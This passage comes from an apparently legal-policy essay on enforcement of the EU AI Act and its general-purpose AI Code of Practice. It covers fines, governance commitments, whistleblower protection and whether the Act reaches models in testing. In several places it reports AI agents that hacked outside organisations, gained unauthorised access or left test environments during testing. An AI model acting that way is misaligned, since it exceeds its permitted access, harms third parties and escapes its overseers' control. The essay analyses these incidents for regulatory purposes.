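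According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

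The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office talks to the provider about its practices and asks for improvements. According to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

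The Commission took the first formal step on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. That is more companies than had signed the Code, so some recipients were almost certainly not signatories.

The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. Those providers' earlier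 cooperation seems to have spared them at least one formal procedure.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives a closer view, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. In his account, the requests show that the Office expects companies to have done several things already:

- checked whether their models count as general-purpose models, and whether they carry systemic risk;
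- prepared the necessary documentation;
- appointed a representative;
- signed the Code, or complied with "its three chapters another way".

Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The last item on Mätzler's list differs slightly from Article 55(2), which requires a company that has not signed the Code to show another way of meeting its duties under Article 55(1), not another way of complying with the Code's chapters. This may just be Mätzler's shorthand. But if the AI Office thinks in these terms, it will probably compare every company with the Code measure by measure, and a company without a board risk committee would have to explain what it has instead. The Code would then shape the governance of companies that chose not to sign it, even though the Commission never gave it general validity.

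The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. It can use these to check what signatories report about themselves. For example, an employee could tell the Office that a company's risk officer lacks real independence, which would be hard to see from a Model Report.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies hacked outside organisations during the summer. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises reporting by Euronews.

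On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open proceedings that month, though the decision might not come until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

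According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research, because it exempts research activities.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code, but they have still received formal questions and may be investigated. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to decide how closely to follow the approach in its guidelines. It could concentrate on whether the two companies kept their commitments, for example by following their own Frameworks when they tested the agents. It could also find that they kept every commitment but still did not do enough under Article 55(1)(b), since the Code gives them no presumption of conformity.

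## Do the governance measures go beyond what the Act requires?

Several governance measures go beyond the wording of Articles 53 and 55, including the six-monthly Model Report and the two-day deadline for reporting some incidents. Whether this is overreach depends on how free companies are to refuse the Code and on how much the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks already includes.

### Meta's refusal

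On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. He did not name the measures, so it is unclear whether he meant the governance ones. He also cited a letter from more than 40 European companies asking the EU to pause the Act, but those companies were complaining about the law itself.

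Governance does not seem to have been the main obstacle for other companies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which contains all five governance commitments. Meta rejected the Code but has a written safety policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites its second version, from 2026. A company can evidently reject the Code and still accept something close to Commitment 1.

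The Code is legally voluntary, and Article 55(2) lets a company show compliance in another way, which is the usual reply to Meta. But companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins predicts in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Office may, for practical reasons, expect them to meet standards comparable to the Code's. The firm adds that holding them to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature.

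Whether this reply holds depends on how the AI Office treats alternatives to the Code. If it accepts ones that really differ, such as reporting only when a company's risks change, Meta's objection loses most of its force. If it asks every company that takes such an approach why it has no six-monthly report, the Code will work much like a binding rule, although the EU legislature never adopted it as one.

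Latham & Watkins also expect the Safety and Security Chapter to cause "significant administrative efforts" and complain that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. These criticisms are in tension, since clearer criteria would probably make the text longer and more prescriptive.

### Can the Act tell a company how to organise itself?

The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is most plausible for Commitment 8. Article 55 does not mention boards, risk officers or internal audit. Latham & Watkins also warn that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures "may conflict with existing processes and responsibility concepts".

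The Code presumes that a company's governance arrangement is sufficient only if the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research. A company whose head of research also runs its safety evaluations would have to split the job or give up the presumption.

Measure 8.1 also accepts other arrangements, so a company may give this one up. The Chapter's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, allows for different kinds of company law, under which a company may have either a single board that both manages and supervises, as is common in the United States, or two separate bodies, as in Germany.

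The company in the example could therefore keep its head of research in both roles if it could show that its allocation of responsibilities was still clear and suitable. But every signatory must decide who oversees, manages, monitors and checks the handling of systemic risk. The legal question is whether Article 55(1)(b) requires even that decision.

There is a good argument that the Act requires some of the governance measures. A company acts only through people, so it cannot assess a risk continuously unless assessing it is somebody's job. Some mitigations, such as delaying a launch, also need a person with the authority to order them. The Chapter's recital on interpretation limits this argument by tying every measure to the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a company would not need a committee that contributed nothing to either task.

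However, this argument shows only that someone must be responsible, not that the board must oversee that person or that an auditor must check the work.

The Chapter's glossary also gives the objectors some support. It defines systemic risk management as processes and measures "to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk", including assessment and mitigation. Management is therefore the broader term. Commitment 8 is about "managing" systemic risks, whereas Article 55(1)(b) mentions only assessing and mitigating them. But the glossary also counts Commitment 8 as a form of mitigation. A court would not have to follow either definition, because the parties to a voluntary code cannot decide what the Act means.

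On balance, naming the responsible people and giving them enough resources fits within Article 55(1)(b). A separate risk executive and an internal audit function go beyond what the article's wording easily supports, but the Code does not require them.

Much of this was also familiar to the companies. In an Oxford comparison from April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies for counterparts to the third draft's safety and security measures. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The Framework is the clearest example among the governance measures, as Pistillo cites 2025 versions of such policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This overlap weakens the complaint that the Code imposes an unfamiliar burden, but it does not show that the Act requires the measures. A passage in a policy document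 also does not prove that the company follows it.

### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The drafters dropped some firm commitments between March and July 2025. The table compares the commitments in the European Commission's third draft with those in the final Chapter.

| Subject | Third draft | Final Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against staff | A separate commitment not to retaliate | One example of a healthy risk culture |
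| Telling staff how to report | A yearly notice about an AI Office mailbox, if one exists | A yearly notice about the company's own whistleblower policy, also as an example |
| Outside assessment before launch | Independent risk assessments, including model evaluations | Independent model evaluations |
| Outside assessment after launch | Help for exploratory assessments by outsiders | Free model access for an adequate number of outside evaluators |
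| Publication | Information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks, where necessary | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, where necessary |
| Questions from the AI Office | Clarifications on request, including in interviews | Records on request, with no promise of interviews |

The change on retaliation matters most. Under the March text, a company that dismissed an employee for writing to the AI Office about a systemic risk would have broken a commitment outright. Under the final text, the company promises to "promote a healthy risk culture". The dismissal would be strong evidence that it had not done so, but the company could argue that its risk culture was healthy in other respects.

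The final example is broader than the draft's in one way. The draft protected workers, while the final text refers to anyone who obtained the information through work for the company, which should include contractors.

Outside evaluators now have a firmer promise than employees do. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory commits not to take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing its model or publishing their findings, as long as they meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. The signatory normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

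The final text still requires outside evaluation before launch, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The second is for a company that searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Even with these exceptions, the Code goes beyond the Act, because Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to carry it out. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate".

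Publication was already conditional in March, so the final text narrowed only what companies must publish.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in their statement on the final Chapter that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not specify the constraints or the changes that resulted from them. They described whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law that others needed to fill. They recommended a dedicated AI Office channel for anonymous reports that would give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including response deadlines and options for public disclosure.

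This suggests one reason the drafters may have been willing to turn non-retaliation into an example. A company can promise in a code not to retaliate, but the code does not give employees a right that a court will enforce. EU whistleblower law creates such rights, but only for people who report breaches of the law, and a model can pose a systemic risk before anyone has broken a law. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, but a channel alone does not give those rights to people who report risks that involve no breach.

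### Is the Code too weak?

Critics outside industry tend to worry that the EU's rules do too little. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, who called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that the AI Office cannot enforce the Act through information requests alone. Neither was criticising the governance commitments specifically.

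A valid criticism of the governance measures is that they leave most of the important judgements to the company. It writes its own Framework, sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office receives the Model Report by launch, but the Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's approval. A board committee may then do little more than confirm that the company met its own criteria.

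Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can say they have fixed a problem, or can shut down one model and use another. He suggested that regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code and clarify which mitigations they could demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer solves the safety problem.

The chairs were also concerned about the AI Office's capacity. They supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, and urged the Commission to change its recruitment rules to attract technical experts. Without enough specialists, the Office would struggle to challenge a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable, however detailed the Model Report was.

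The two sides' complaints can both be right, because the Code can require documents and roles that are not in the Act and still leave the decisive judgement to the company.

### Does the Act apply to models still in testing?

The Code covers models well before their release. Signatories promise to run lighter evaluations at set points during development, and to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", a phrase that is not in Article 55(1)(c).

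Article 55(1)(b) supports some of this, because the systemic risks that it covers include those from a model's development. But two other provisions point the other way:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before companies place them on the market or put them into service.
- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

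The conflict between these provisions became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during testing, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

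In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, and includes later development of the model by the same provider. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies throughout that lifecycle. Yet the Commission's *Scope and objectives* page states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

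These positions are compatible if the duties apply only to models that reach the market but also cover the development of those models. A company that trained a model in January and released it in July would need to have assessed the risks of training it. A model that was never released would create no duty. This reading gives effect to both the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) and Article 2(8). But it makes enforcement before release difficult, because the authorities cannot be sure that the company will place the model on the market.

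Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes a stricter view. In comments summarised by Bot Mutiny, he argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official thought the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

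The official's position makes practical sense but is hard to find in the Act's text. The definition of a systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, which helps determine which risks a provider must assess. But the Act's scope depends on placing a model on the market or putting a system into service, and both normally involve a decision by the company. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models.

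The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exclusion, but this gives the Commission only weak support. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check conformity. An agent that unexpectedly gets out of a laboratory test does not fit that description well.

Pistillo offers a better route for the Commission, based on what companies do with their models before release. The argument has three steps:

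1. A company that makes an AI system available to its own staff in the EU arguably puts that system into service.
2. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
3. Later tests of the model therefore no longer take place before market placement, so Article 2(8) does not exclude them.

Companies commonly use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

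The argument has weaknesses. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(1)(a), on the Act's scope, mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems, not for models. Pistillo treats the question as open.

Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. A model trained only to study how deception arises could qualify, but a company's next commercial model almost certainly would not.

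The choice between these readings can change the outcome. Suppose a company starts pre-training a model on 1 January. On 1 April, staff in its Dublin office begin using the model to write code for the company's products. During a test on 1 May, the model enters the systems of another business in the EU. The company releases the model on 1 July.

| Reading | When the Act first applies | Does it cover the test on 1 May? |
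|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of Articles 2(8) and 3(63) | 1 July | No |
| Commission official's view | 1 May, when the model affects the EU market | Yes, from the escape |
| Pistillo's argument on internal use | 1 April | Yes |
| Commission's lifecycle view | 1 January | Yes |

The Commission may already have applied one of the broader readings. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If those models were not yet on the market, the Commission must believe that the reporting duty can apply during testing. If they were already on the market, the exclusion would not have helped OpenAI.

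OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so even if the Act does not cover their tests, they promised to manage and report risks during development. Signatories recognised that their measures should cover development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". The two companies could argue that the Chapter applies to general-purpose AI models, that the Act's definition of the term prevails, and that this definition, in Article 3(63), leaves out models still in development. But the narrow definition would make the word "before" pointless, so it is unlikely to be what they agreed to.
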